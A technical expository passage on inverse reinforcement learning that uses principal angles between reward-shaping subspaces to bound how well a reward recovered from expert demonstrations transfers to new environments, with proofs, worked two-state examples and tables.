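
Two lines through the origin form a single angle. Two subspaces V and W of dimension m form m of them, the principal angles, which Camille Jordan introduced in 1875. To find the first, choose a unit vector v₁ in V and a unit vector w₁ in W that are as nearly parallel as possible, and let θ₁ be the angle between them. Then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen:

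cos θ_i = max ⟨v, w⟩ over unit vectors v in V and w in W, with v ⊥ v₁, …, v_{i−1} and w ⊥ w₁, …, w_{i−1}.

For two transition laws P and P′, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define θ_i(P, P′) as the i-th principal angle between U_P and U_P′. There are as many angles as states. They lie between 0 and 90 degrees and increase from θ₁ to θ_m = θ_max.

The principal angles between V and W can be computed directly from a singular value decomposition. Let the columns of Q_V and Q_W be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. Every unit vector in V has the form Q_V x for a unit vector x, and likewise for W, so ⟨v, w⟩ = xᵀ(Q_Vᵀ Q_W)y. Maximizing this over unit vectors x and y, and then repeatedly over directions perpendicular to the previous ones, gives the singular values of Q_Vᵀ Q_W, which are therefore the cosines of the principal angles. *Perturbation of invariant subspaces for ill-conditioned eigensystem*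 (2022) defines the angles this way. For transition laws, one orthonormalizes the columns of E − γP⁰ and of E − γP¹ to get Q_V and Q_W, and then computes the singular values of the |S| × |S| matrix Q_Vᵀ Q_W.

Small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, which are all close to one. An angle of 3.8° has cosine 0.9978 and an angle of 0.37° has cosine 0.99998, so rounding errors can hide the difference between a tiny angle and zero. Using the sines avoids this problem. They are the singular values of (I − Q_V Q_Vᵀ)Q_W, the component of the second basis orthogonal to the first subspace.

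The sines also have a direct meaning for rewards. According to *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026), sin θ_max is the largest distance from a unit vector in one subspace to the other subspace. It is also the spectral norm of Π_V − Π_W, where Π denotes the orthogonal projection onto a subspace. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.) The same reasoning, applied to the smallest of the remaining angles, gives a lower bound. If u is a shaping term of the source P⁰ and is perpendicular to the constants, then for any other law P

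sin θ₂ · ‖u‖₂ ≤ distance from u to U_P ≤ sin θ_max · ‖u‖₂.

Let u be the error in a recovered reward. It lies in U_P⁰, so the source expert gives no information about it. If P is a second source, the distance from u to U_P should be large, so that the second expert's behavior rules the error out. The angle θ₂ determines the lower bound on this distance. If P is the target, the distance should be small because the regret there grows with it, and θ_max determines the upper bound. The two-expert theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore uses θ₂, and their one-expert theorem uses θ_max.

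### The first two angles and the rank condition

The first principal angle between two transition laws is always zero because the constant reward lies in both shaping subspaces. The search can pick the same vector from each, with every entry equal to 1/√(|S||A|), which gives an inner product of 1. Later steps of the search involve only shaping terms perpendicular to the constants.

The number of zero principal angles between two subspaces is the dimension of their intersection. So θ₂ > 0 means that U_P⁰ and U_P¹ share only the constants, which is the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues.

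The angle θ₂ also measures the margin by which the condition holds. The matrix [Q₀, Q₁], which has the two orthonormal bases side by side as its 2|S| columns, has singular values √(1 + cos θ_i) and √(1 − cos θ_i) = √2 sin(θ_i/2). One of these is zero because of the constants, and the next smallest is √2 sin(θ₂/2). If that is also zero, the rank is below 2|S| − 1. If it is small but positive, the matrix has the highest possible rank but is close to one of lower rank. The angle θ₂ therefore quantifies the conditioning that Cao and colleagues remark on.

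Other measures of the margin can mislead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that their example satisfies the rank condition by showing that a 3 × 3 submatrix has a positive determinant, βγ(1 − γ). As γ approaches one, this determinant tends to zero, even though the angle between the subspaces grows.

θ₂ can be positive only if the two transition laws differ in at least |S| − 1 state-action pairs. If a function v of the state satisfies P⁰v = P¹v, then (E − γP⁰)v = (E − γP¹)v, so this shaping term belongs to both subspaces. Such functions form a space of dimension |S| minus the rank of P⁰ − P¹, and E − γP⁰ maps different functions to different rewards. A positive θ₂ therefore requires P⁰ − P¹ to have rank at least |S| − 1, which is possible only if the laws differ in at least that many pairs. With 20 states, two environments that differ in 18 pairs leave a non-constant part of the reward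 undetermined, however large the differences are. The two-state example needs only one changed pair.

### The angle in the example

In the example, θ₂ is also the largest angle, since there are only two. Recall that, apart from the constants, (1, 1, 0, 0) spans U_P⁰ and (1 − b, 1, 0, 0) spans U_P¹, where b = γβ. Subtracting the mean from each vector makes it perpendicular to the constants:

- from (1, 1, 0, 0) one gets ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which has length 1;
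- from (1 − b, 1, 0, 0) one gets a vector w with ‖w‖₂² = (1 − b)² + 1 − (2 − b)²/4 = 1 − b + ¾b².

The inner product of the two is 1 − b/2. Dividing its square by ‖w‖₂² gives cos²θ₂, and hence

sin²θ₂ = ½b² / (1 − b + ¾b²), or equivalently tan θ₂ = √2 b/(2 − b).

For small β, sin θ₂ is approximately b/√2 = 0.64β. With its mean removed, r̂ − r^E is (1, 1, −1, −1), which lies in U_P⁰ and has length 2, so its distance from U_P¹ is exactly 2 sin θ₂.

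| β | θ₂ | Distance between r̂ and r^E modulo U_P¹ | Second expert's regret under r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 0.013 | 0.000011 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| 0.3 | 12.4° | 0.43 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 35.8° | 1.17 | 0.18 |

The rank is 3 in every row. The largest β for which P¹ is a valid transition law is 0.75. At that value, the expert falls 0.18 short of optimal under the reversed reward, so even a crude estimate of the expert's behavior would be enough to rule that reward out.

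The same formula applies to the corrected target with b = 0.9, since its shaping subspace is the span of the constants and (0.1, 1, 0, 0). The angle between this subspace and U_P⁰ is 49.2°, which gives 2 sin 49.2° = 1.51, the distance the paper reports. For the law as printed, the angle would be 23.7°.

The dynamics enter the formula only through the product γβ. When γ is small, the agent's behavior depends little on where its actions lead, so changing the dynamics reveals little about its reward. With γ = 0.1, even the strongest version of the second source, β = 0.75, makes an angle of only 3.2° with the first. At γ = 0, every shaping subspace consists of all rewards that depend only on the state, so the principal angles are zero for every pair of environments.

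### Similar dynamics have small angles

If P and P′ are close, their shaping subspaces should be close too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

sin θ_max(P, P′) ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) · √(|S|/|A|) · ‖P − P′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm.

A short proof uses the fact that sin θ_max is the largest distance from a unit vector in U_P to U_P′. Any unit vector u in U_P can be written as u = (E − γP)v for some v. The vector (E − γP′)v lies in U_P′ and differs from u by γ(P − P′)v, so the distance from u to U_P′ is at most γ‖P − P′‖ · ‖v‖₂.

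It remains to show that v cannot be too long. Let s be the state where |v| is largest, and write ‖v‖_∞ for its value there. Whatever the next state is, |v| is no larger than this. For every action a, the entry of u at (s,a) is v(s) minus γ times an average of v, so its absolute value is at least (1 − γ)‖v‖_∞. There are |A| such entries, and therefore

1 = ‖u‖₂² ≥ |A|(1 − γ)²‖v‖_∞² ≥ (|A|/|S|)(1 − γ)²‖v‖₂².

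This bounds ‖v‖₂ by √(|S|/|A|)/(1 − γ), which completes the proof.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the same constant differently. They show that the smallest singular value of E − γP is at least (1 − γ)√(|A|/|S|), which is equivalent to the bound on v, and then apply Sun Ji-Guang's 1987 perturbation result for orthogonal projections. The inequality also follows from a one-sided theorem in *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020), which bounds the sine of the largest angle between the leading singular subspaces of two matrices by the norm of the matrices' difference divided by a gap. This gap is between the last singular value inside one matrix's subspace and the first outside the other's. Since E − γP has only |S| columns, no nonzero singular value lies outside the subspace, so the gap is the smallest singular value.

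More familiar theorems give a slightly weaker result here. Wedin's 1972 theorem, as *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) presents it, has an extra factor of √2, subtracts the size of the perturbation from the gap, and applies only if the perturbation is smaller than the gap. The Davis–Kahan theorem is for symmetric matrices, so one would have to apply it to the product of E − γP with its transpose. As *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* notes, the gap is then between squared singular values. For shaping subspaces, this would replace 1/(1 − γ) with its square.

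### How tight the bound is

The bound is nearly tight in some environments. One example has two states and two actions, and under P the state never changes. The shaping terms are then (1 − γ)v(s), which are small compared with v. Under P′, action 0 switches the state with a small probability ε, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. A calculation like the one above shows that the angle between the two subspaces is approximately γε/(1 − γ). The norm ‖P − P′‖ is 2ε, so the bound is too large by a factor of only two. With γ = 0.9, a switching probability of 1% rotates the subspace by about 5°. In environments where states persist, the angle can therefore grow by the factor 1/(1 − γ), because the effect of a small change in the dynamics accumulates over the agent's horizon.

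In the two-state example the bound is much looser. Let P′ be the second source with β = 0, under which the next state is 0 with probability 0.25 whatever the agent does. Then P¹ − P′ has a single nonzero row, (β, −β), and its norm is √2 β. The bound on the sine is 9 · √2 β ≈ 12.7β, whereas the true value is about 0.64β. At β = 0.1 the bound is about 1.27, which is uninformative because a sine is never more than one.

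The general bound is loose here because the small singular value belongs to a nearly constant v, and adding a constant to v does not change (P¹ − P′)v. The estimate of the smallest singular value adds little to the gap, since the proof guarantees 0.1 and the actual value for P′ is 0.13. For the shaping term ½(1, 1, −1, −1), for example, v equals −1.75 in state 0 and −2.75 in state 1. Its length is 3.3, but only the difference of 1 between the two states matters. Subtracting the mean from v reduces its length to 0.71, and the same argument then bounds the sine by 0.9β, not far above 0.64β. In environments where the agent's current state soon has little effect on its later states, it is therefore better to compute the angles directly than to rely on the general bound.

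### Different dynamics can have small angles too

Transition laws that are far apart can have the same shaping subspace, so the converse of the perturbation bound is false. For example, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 under the first source P⁰ and 0.25 under P′. The difference between these laws has norm √2 ≈ 1.41, which gives a bound of 12.7 on the sine, but all principal angles between the two laws are zero.

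Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain this with a short calculation. Suppose P′(·|s,a) = P(·|s,a) + Δ, with the same vector Δ for every state and action. Then P′v and Pv differ by the constant ⟨Δ, v⟩, and because (E − γP) maps a constant c to (1 − γ)c,

(E − γP′)v = (E − γP)(v − γ⟨Δ, v⟩/(1 − γ)).

P and P′ therefore have the same shaping terms. Δ changes where the agent tends to end up, but not the difference made by choosing one action over another. An expert faces the same decisions under P⁰ and P′, so observing it under P′ as well reduces statistical error but adds no other information about which rewards fit.

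The calculation also suggests an easy way to tighten the bound. Constants lie in every shaping subspace, so we can subtract the same row Δ from every row of P − P′ before taking the norm, choosing Δ to minimize the result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do this in effect when they show that the second expert is nearly optimal under r̂. They replace P⁰ with P′, which leaves the subspace unchanged, and then compare P′ with P¹, for which the norm is only √2 β.

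A large difference in transition probabilities is therefore a poor guide for choosing two informative environments in which to collect demonstrations. For example, changing the wind in a simulator so that it pushes the agent toward the same places, whatever its state and action, would change P greatly but add no information. Useful changes make the consequences of actions differ from one another in new ways.

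### Angles in larger environments

With more than two states, θ₂ and θ_max can be far apart. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed sets of ten deterministic environments with 20 states and 5 actions by an evolutionary search over the principal angles. Their setting has a finite horizon, and the rewards that the expert leaves undetermined can also include changes in unreachable states, but the definition of the angles is the same. Averaged over pairs and over 20 runs, they measured the following, here converted from radians:

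| Set of environments | Average θ₂ | Average θ_max |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0° | 0° |
| Similar | 0° | 56° |
| Uniformly diverse | 1.7° | 66° |
| Arbitrarily diverse | 33° | 83° |

In the second row, the environments share at least one non-constant shaping direction almost exactly, although other directions differ by 56° on average. Two experts from such a pair would not identify the reward. A reward learned in one environment also may not transfer to the other, since an undetermined shaping term can keep up to sin 56° = 83% of its length there. The angles alone do not guarantee the consistently good transfer that Villin and colleagues describe between these environments, because the search for this set minimized θ₂, while the guarantee for a single source depends on θ_max.

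A large θ₂ seems hard to obtain for all pairs at once. The search for the set in the third row had a target of 45° but ended at an average of 1.7°. This may be partly because θ₂ is the smallest of the 19 angles that are not automatically zero, so a single shared direction is enough to make it small.

One has to compute θ₂ from the shaping subspaces, not from their orthogonal complements, which Villin and colleagues denote by U_P. The nonzero angles between two subspaces equal those between their complements, so θ_max is the same either way, but the number of zero angles differs. In the infinite-horizon model with 20 states and 5 actions, the complements have dimension 80 in a space of dimension 100. Any two of them intersect in a subspace of dimension at least 60, so their second angle is always zero.

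### Angles from estimated dynamics

A learner often has to estimate the source dynamics as well, for instance by counting observed transitions. Let P̂⁰ and P̂¹ be the estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for every i

|sin θ_i(P⁰, P¹) − sin θ_i(P̂⁰, P̂¹)| ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) · √(|S|/|A|) · (‖P⁰ − P̂⁰‖ + ‖P¹ − P̂¹‖).

To see why, let Π₀ and Π₁ be the projections onto the two shaping subspaces. The sines are singular values of (I − Π₁)Π₀, and the singular values of a matrix move by at most the spectral norm of the change in the matrix. Replacing both projections by their estimates therefore moves each sine by at most the sum of the two projection errors, measured in spectral norm. Each error is the sine of the largest angle between a true subspace and its estimate, which the perturbation bound limits.

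The error in the sines is therefore at most proportional to the error in the transition probabilities, which shrinks like 1/√n when the learner observes n transitions from each state-action pair. The constant is again pessimistic. In the example with β = 0.1, sin θ₂ is 0.066. The bound guarantees a positive angle only if the combined error of the two transition matrices is below 0.066/9 = 0.0074, which takes roughly 110,000 transitions per pair with typical sampling errors. By a first-order calculation, the actual sampling error of sin θ₂ in this example is about 0.57/√n, which is as large as sin θ₂ itself at n = 70 and a tenth of it at n = 7,000.

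Sampling errors also push a small estimated angle upward. If β = 0, the two subspaces coincide and θ₂ is zero, but two independently estimated subspaces almost never coincide. With 100 transitions from each pair in each environment, the estimated angle at β = 0 averages about 4°, slightly more than the true angle at β = 0.1. The estimated matrix almost always has rank 3 in both cases, so testing the rank condition on estimated dynamics will nearly always indicate that two experts are enough, even when the second adds nothing. A small estimated θ₂ is evidence of a positive angle only if it clearly exceeds what sampling noise alone would produce.

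## Transfer from two source environments to any target

Suppose a learner observes the expert in two source environments, P⁰ and P¹, and finds a reward r̂ under which the expert is ε̂-optimal in both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the second principal angle θ₂ between P⁰ and P¹ is positive, then under every transition law P

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

This result uses the same assumptions as the two-sided regret bound. The constant σ describes the source environments. The bound depends on the target only through η, so a guarantee for all targets needs an η that is valid under every transition law.

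If the target were one of the sources, the regret would be at most ε̂/(ησ). Extending the guarantee to any target multiplies this bound by 1/sin²(θ₂/2). This factor equals 2 when θ₂ is 90° and is approximately 4/θ₂² for small angles in radians, so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times larger. In a gridworld experiment by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, transfer also improves as θ₂ grows.

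### Two slabs around the expert reward

The proof starts in the sources. By the lower regret bound, an expert that is ε̂-optimal under r̂ puts r̂ within

ρ = √(2ε̂/σ)

of r^E modulo that source's shaping subspace. Geometrically, r̂ lies in a slab around r^E that has thickness 2ρ and extends without limit in the directions of the shaping subspace. The second expert adds another slab, tilted relative to the first, and r̂ must lie in both.

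In a plane, the two slabs are strips whose center lines cross at r^E with angle θ₂. Their overlap is a rhombus whose far corners lie on the line that bisects θ₂. A point on this line at distance ℓ from r^E is ℓ sin(θ₂/2) away from each center line, so the far corners are at distance ρ/sin(θ₂/2) from r^E. The rhombus gets longer as θ₂ shrinks, and this distance grows from 1.4ρ at a right angle to 11.5ρ at 10°.

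In higher dimensions, each pair of principal vectors spans a plane with its own angle and rhombus. The smallest nonzero angle produces the longest rhombus, so the theorem depends on θ₂ and not on θ_max. The constants make θ₁ = 0, but they can be ignored because they don't affect any decision.

The algebra is short. Let x be r̂ − r^E with its mean removed, so that ‖x‖₂ is the distance between the two rewards modulo the constants. Let Π₀ and Π₁ be the orthogonal projections onto the two shaping subspaces. The squared distances modulo these subspaces add up to

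‖x − Π₀x‖₂² + ‖x − Π₁x‖₂² = 2‖x‖₂² − ⟨x, (Π₀ + Π₁)x⟩.

The nonzero eigenvalues of Π₀ + Π₁ are the squares of the nonzero singular values of [Q₀, Q₁], which are 1 + cos θ_i and 1 − cos θ_i. The largest is 2 and belongs to the constants. Since x is perpendicular to the constants, the inner product on the right is at most (1 + cos θ₂)‖x‖₂². The left side is at most 2ρ², and hence

(1 − cos θ₂)‖x‖₂² ≤ 2ρ², or ‖x‖₂ ≤ ρ/sin(θ₂/2),

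because 1 − cos θ₂ = 2 sin²(θ₂/2). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach the same inequality by a longer route. They split the error into a part inside each shaping subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and then maximize its length over all directions that are consistent with both splits.

It remains to go from the reward to the target. Every shaping subspace U_P contains the constants, so the distance between r̂ and r^E modulo U_P is at most ‖x‖₂. The upper regret bound then gives

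SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ ‖x‖₂²/(2η) ≤ ρ²/(2η sin²(θ₂/2)) = ε̂/[ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

The projection argument uses only the sum of the two squared distances, so if the experts have different estimation errors ε̂₀ and ε̂₁, the theorem holds with their average in place of ε̂. If a learner has many demonstrations from one source but few from the other, the second source still limits the guarantee, because the average is ε̂₁/2 even when ε̂₀ = 0.

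### The bound in the two-state example

In the two-state example, the reversed reward r̂ = −r^E has a regret of 0.48 in the target. Its distance from r^E is 2 modulo the constants, 0 modulo the first shaping subspace and 2 sin θ₂ modulo the second. With ρ = 2 sin θ₂, the geometric step gives

‖x‖₂ ≤ 2 sin θ₂/sin(θ₂/2) = 4 cos(θ₂/2).

The last column of the following table shows the theorem's bound with ησ = 1 and ε̂ set to the second expert's regret under r̂. That regret is the smallest tolerance at which an IRL algorithm would accept the reversed reward. If ησ exceeded 1, the lower regret bound would be larger than the upper one, so ησ is at most 1 and the actual bounds are at least as large as those shown.

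| β | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) | Bound on the distance (true value 2) | Bound on the regret if ησ = 1 (true value 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98,000 | 4.00 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 4.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 3.98 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 3.81 | 1.9 |

The geometric step is within a factor of two in every row, even though the angle changes by a factor of almost a hundred. The slack comes from using the same ρ for both sources when the first distance is zero. The sum-of-squares version gives at most 2.83. If the learner knows that the error lies entirely in the first shaping subspace, it can divide the error's distance from the second subspace by sin θ₂, which gives exactly 2.

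The step is tight for errors that point halfway between the two subspaces, toward a far corner of the rhombus. At β = 0.1, an error of length 2 in this direction is 0.067 away from each shaping subspace, whereas r̂ − r^E is 0 away from one and 0.13 from the other. Improving the lemma therefore requires more information than a common bound on the two distances.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether their transfer bounds are tight, but their example shows that the dependence on the angle is unavoidable up to a constant. As β shrinks, θ₂² and the second expert's regret under r̂ both fall in proportion to β², but the regret in the target stays at 0.48. Any guarantee proportional to ε̂ must therefore contain a factor that grows at least as fast as 1/θ₂², so any large improvement has to come from η and σ.

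To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in every target, even with ησ = 1, the learner needs ε̂ ≤ 0.0094 at β = 0.75 but ε̂ ≤ 0.000001 at β = 0.01.

### Exact policies and shared shaping terms

With ε̂ = 0, the bound is zero for every target as long as θ₂ > 0. This is the earlier result for exactly known policies, since θ₂ > 0 is equivalent to the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. An angle of 0.01° then identifies the reward as well as one of 80°, and the size of the angle matters only when ε̂ is positive.

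The two shaping subspaces can also come from the same dynamics. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can be identified from two experts in the same environment if they discount the future differently and the actions' consequences differ enough. The geometric step applies unchanged. In the second source of the example with β = 0.75, the shaping subspaces of an expert with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.5 meet at 17.7°, which gives a factor of 42. This is worse than the factor of 11 from the two different sources, but the observer doesn't have to change the environment.

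If θ₂ = 0, the bound is infinite. This is correct for a guarantee that covers all targets, because some non-constant error then fits both experts exactly but affects behavior in another environment. A particular target is still safe if its shaping subspace contains W, the intersection of the two sources' shaping subspaces.

The proof above extends to this situation if one removes from r̂ − r^E its whole component in W instead of only its mean. The relevant angle is then the first principal angle that is not zero, known as the Friedrichs angle θ_F. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) contains the necessary eigenvalue result: the largest eigenvalue below one of the average (Π₀ + Π₁)/2 is (1 + cos θ_F)/2. For every target whose shaping subspace contains W, the regret is therefore at most

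ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ_F/2)].

Rolland and colleagues give an economic example where this version is needed. A firm chooses how much to invest, and its state is its capital and a productivity level that evolves independently of its choices. The model has 400 states, and the two source environments differ in how volatile productivity is, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The combined matrix has rank 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward up to a constant, so W has 248 dimensions. The first 248 principal angles are zero, so the theorem with θ₂ guarantees nothing. Yet they found that W lies inside the shaping subspace of a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6. A reward that fits both experts exactly therefore transfers there exactly, and one that fits them approximately has regret bounded in terms of θ_F.

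### More than two sources

For K experts in K environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose computing θ₂ for every pair and using the largest value. This is valid because additional experts can only narrow down the reward further. They note that the rule may be loose for more than two sources. It requires a single pair to rule out every non-constant error, although it is enough for each error to be ruled out by some source.

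A small environment shows how much this can matter. It has three states, 0, 1 and 2, two actions, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. In source k, action 1 in state 0 leads to state k. In all three sources, every other state-action pair leads to a uniformly random state.

Action 0 has the same consequences in all sources, and a shaping term's entries for action 0 determine its potential v. A term in the shaping subspaces of both source k and source l therefore has the same potential in both. The two sources must also give the same entry for action 1 in state 0, so v(0) − γv(k) = v(0) − γv(l), and v(k) = v(l). The shaping subspaces of each pair of sources therefore have a two-dimensional intersection. The combined matrix of any pair has rank 4 instead of the required 5, so the best-pair rule gives an infinite bound.

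Only constant potentials satisfy v(0) = v(1) = v(2), so the three sources together identify the reward up to a constant. For example, the shaping term with v = 1 in state 2 and v = 0 elsewhere fits the experts in sources 0 and 1 perfectly, but not the expert in source 2. Rolland and colleagues' rank test for three experts requires a larger matrix, built from all three transition laws, to have rank 3|S| − 1. Here the rank is 8, as required.

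Without the constants, the three shaping subspaces are planes through the origin of the same three-dimensional space. Two such planes always share a line, but these three meet only at the origin. Slabs around two of the planes overlap in an infinitely long beam, and the slab around the third plane cuts it to a finite length.

The argument with projections measures this length. Give each source a weight w_k ≥ 0, with the weights summing to one, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_k w_kΠ_k among rewards perpendicular to the constants. Taking the weighted sum of squared distances as before gives

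(1 − λ)‖x‖₂² ≤ Σ_k w_k‖x − Π_kx‖₂² ≤ 2ε̂/σ,

and so, if λ < 1, the regret under every transition law is at most

ε̂ / [ησ(1 − λ)].

The quantity 1 − λ replaces sin²(θ₂/2), and they are equal when there are two sources with weight ½ each. If all weights are positive, λ < 1 exactly when the sources jointly identify the reward up to a constant.

Mathematicians know the case of equal weights from the study of algorithms that project repeatedly onto several subspaces. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010) generalized the cosine of the Friedrichs angle to any number of subspaces, as the Friedrichs number c. Reich and Zalas (2017), in *The Optimal Error Bound for the Method of Simultaneous Projections*, showed how c determines the norm of the averaged projections once their common part is removed. When the sources share only the constants, this norm is λ:

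λ = (1 + (K − 1)c)/K.

In the three-state example with equal weights, 1 − λ is 0.046, which gives a factor of 22, whereas the bound from the best pair is infinite. Weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 reduce the factor to 18. Equal weights work poorly when several sources are nearly identical, because the near-copies take weight from the source that adds information. But the best choice of weights is never worse than the best pair, because the best-pair rule corresponds to putting weight ½ on each of two sources.

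Rolland and colleagues studied the effect of adding source environments in a gridworld with wind. The state includes the wind's direction, which the agent cannot influence, and the source environments differ in how often the wind blows from each direction. Using more experts determined more of the reward, but only up to four experts. They conjecture that this limit is linked to the number of possible wind directions. Rewards that depend only on the wind remained undetermined, as with any exogenous variable. Even so, the reward recovered from four experts led to the optimal policy under wind conditions that none of them had faced.

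## Transfer from one source environment

The expert's behavior in a single source environment bounds only the component of the reward error r̂ − r^E orthogonal to the source's shaping subspace U_P⁰, so the component inside U_P⁰ can be arbitrarily large. A guarantee for another environment therefore requires a bound on the distance between rewards and a target whose shaping subspace is close to U_P⁰.

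Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that r̂ and r^E belong to a reward class of finite diameter D, the largest Euclidean distance between two of its members. For the class in their algorithm, which contains the rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one, D is 2. If the expert is ε̂-optimal under r̂ in the source P⁰, then in every target P

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ (D sin θ_max + √(2ε̂/σ))² / (2η),

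where θ_max is the largest principal angle between P⁰ and P.

The proof needs one decomposition. Let x = r̂ − r^E, and let Π₀ and Π be the orthogonal projections onto U_P⁰ and U_P. The distance between the rewards modulo U_P is the length of

x − Πx = (x − Π₀x) + (Π₀ − Π)x.

The lower regret bound in the source implies that x − Π₀x has length at most √(2ε̂/σ). The spectral norm of Π₀ − Π is sin θ_max, so the other term has length at most D sin θ_max. Substituting the sum of these two bounds into the upper regret bound for the target gives the result.

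The theorem as printed has 2 max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}/η on the right-hand side. This form of the bound is looser, and with perfect data it is four times larger. D can also be measured modulo constants, because both projections leave constants unchanged. In the two-state example, this reduces the distance between r^E and −r^E from 2.83 to 2.

### What more data can and cannot reduce

Multiplying out the square gives

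D² sin²θ_max/(2η) + D sin θ_max √(2ε̂/σ)/η + ε̂/(ησ).

More demonstrations reduce ε̂ and therefore the last two terms. The bound never falls below D² sin²θ_max/(2η), even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

Because of the middle term, the bound approaches the floor slowly. If θ_max is zero, the bound is proportional to ε̂, as it is in the source environment. For any positive angle, the excess over the floor shrinks only like √ε̂ as ε̂ approaches zero. When ε̂ equals σD² sin²θ_max/2, the bound is four times the floor. When ε̂ is a hundredth of that, the bound is 21% above the floor, and collecting more demonstrations from the same source helps little.

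In the example, −r^E fits the expert perfectly under P⁰, so all of the 0.48 regret in the target comes from the floor. The error also points in the worst direction, so the estimate D sin θ_max is exact for D = 2.

The floor can be pessimistic in larger environments because it is based on the case where the whole error points in the worst direction. If the error lies in U_P⁰ and has coordinates c_i along the principal vectors of that subspace, its squared distance from U_P is Σ_i c_i² sin²θ_i, so each component is weighted by its own angle. A learner who knows the target can compute these angles and see which undetermined parts of the reward matter in the target.

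### Small changes in the dynamics

Substituting the norm bound on sin θ_max shows that the floor is at most

(D²/(2η)) · (γ/(1 − γ))² · (|S|/|A|) · ‖P − P⁰‖².

Halving the change in the transition probabilities divides this expression by four. Exact transfer to every environment near the source requires knowing the reward up to a constant, which one expert is not enough to determine, but the loss from a small change in the dynamics is only quadratic in the size of the change. The slack in the norm bound is also squared. For the small perturbations in the two-state example, the norm bound overestimates the sine by a factor of about 20 and therefore the floor by about 400.

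We can check the quadratic dependence by using P⁰ as the source, P¹ as the target and −r^E as the recovered reward.

| β | θ_max | Transfer regret of −r^E | Regret divided by (2 sin θ_max)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 0.000011 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 0.0013 | 0.072 |
| 0.3 | 12.4° | 0.016 | 0.085 |
| 0.75 | 35.8° | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The regret grows by a factor of about 1,400 from β = 0.01 to β = 0.3, while the ratio in the last column grows by less than a quarter. At β = 0.75 the ratio is higher because the agent with the wrong reward also spends much more of its time in state 0, where it makes its mistakes.

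### Why the floor is unavoidable in the worst case

The theorem gives only an upper bound. The lower bound in the two-sided regret lemma implies that the dependence on sin²θ_max is unavoidable, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not state this as a theorem.

Choose a unit vector u in U_P⁰ whose distance from U_P is sin θ_max, and let r̂ = r^E + tu for some t > 0. The two rewards differ by a shaping term of the source, so the expert is exactly optimal under r̂ there. In the target, their distance modulo U_P is t sin θ_max. If the reward class contains r̂, the lower regret bound gives

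SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≥ (σ/2) ‖r̂ − r^E‖₂² sin²θ_max,

where σ must now be valid under the target's dynamics. If the distance between the rewards equals D, this is smaller than the floor by a factor of ησ, and the dependence on the angle is the same.

A better IRL algorithm would not help, because experts with rewards r^E and r̂ behave identically in the source. A learner that sees only this behavior must return the same reward r̃ for both. By the triangle inequality, the distance modulo U_P from r̃ to one of the two rewards is at least (t/2) sin θ_max. If r̃ also belongs to the class, the learner's regret is at least (σ/8)t² sin²θ_max for one of the two experts.

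The same problem arises when the discount factor changes instead of the transition law. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a behavioral model that is invariant to potential shaping cannot guarantee transfer to a different discount factor. The relevant angle is then between im(E − γP) and im(E − γ′P). At the angle of 17.7° found earlier for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, a reward error of length 2 that has no effect at one discount factor can have a quotient distance of 0.61 at the other.

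### Fixing the undetermined part with an anchor

The floor disappears if the user can supply the part of the reward that the source environment does not determine. Economists often do this by assuming that some reference action, such as not buying anything, has a known payoff. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transfer to one given target under an assumption of this kind, for experts regularized with Shannon entropy.

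They choose an anchor policy m and a function g of the state, and require that

Σ_a m(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state s.

In the simplest case, m always takes the reference action and g is zero. The condition gives one equation per state, and the expert's policy leaves one number per state undetermined. Every reward that fits the expert has the form τ log π + (E − γP⁰)V. Averaging this over the anchor's actions gives a linear equation for V, which has a unique solution because γ < 1, so the condition selects exactly one reward.

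Whether the selected reward is the expert's reward depends on g. A constant error in g only shifts the reward by a constant. Any other error adds a non-constant shaping term of the source, which we cannot detect with any amount of source data, and the regret floor can return. In the two-state example, assuming that action 0 always has reward 0 selects the zero reward, which has regret 0.018 in the target. Assuming that action 0 has reward 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0 selects r^E, which has no regret. Demonstrations under P⁰ cannot distinguish between these assumptions. Hao and colleagues take the anchor as correct and study the remaining statistical error.

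### Solving for the source and the target together

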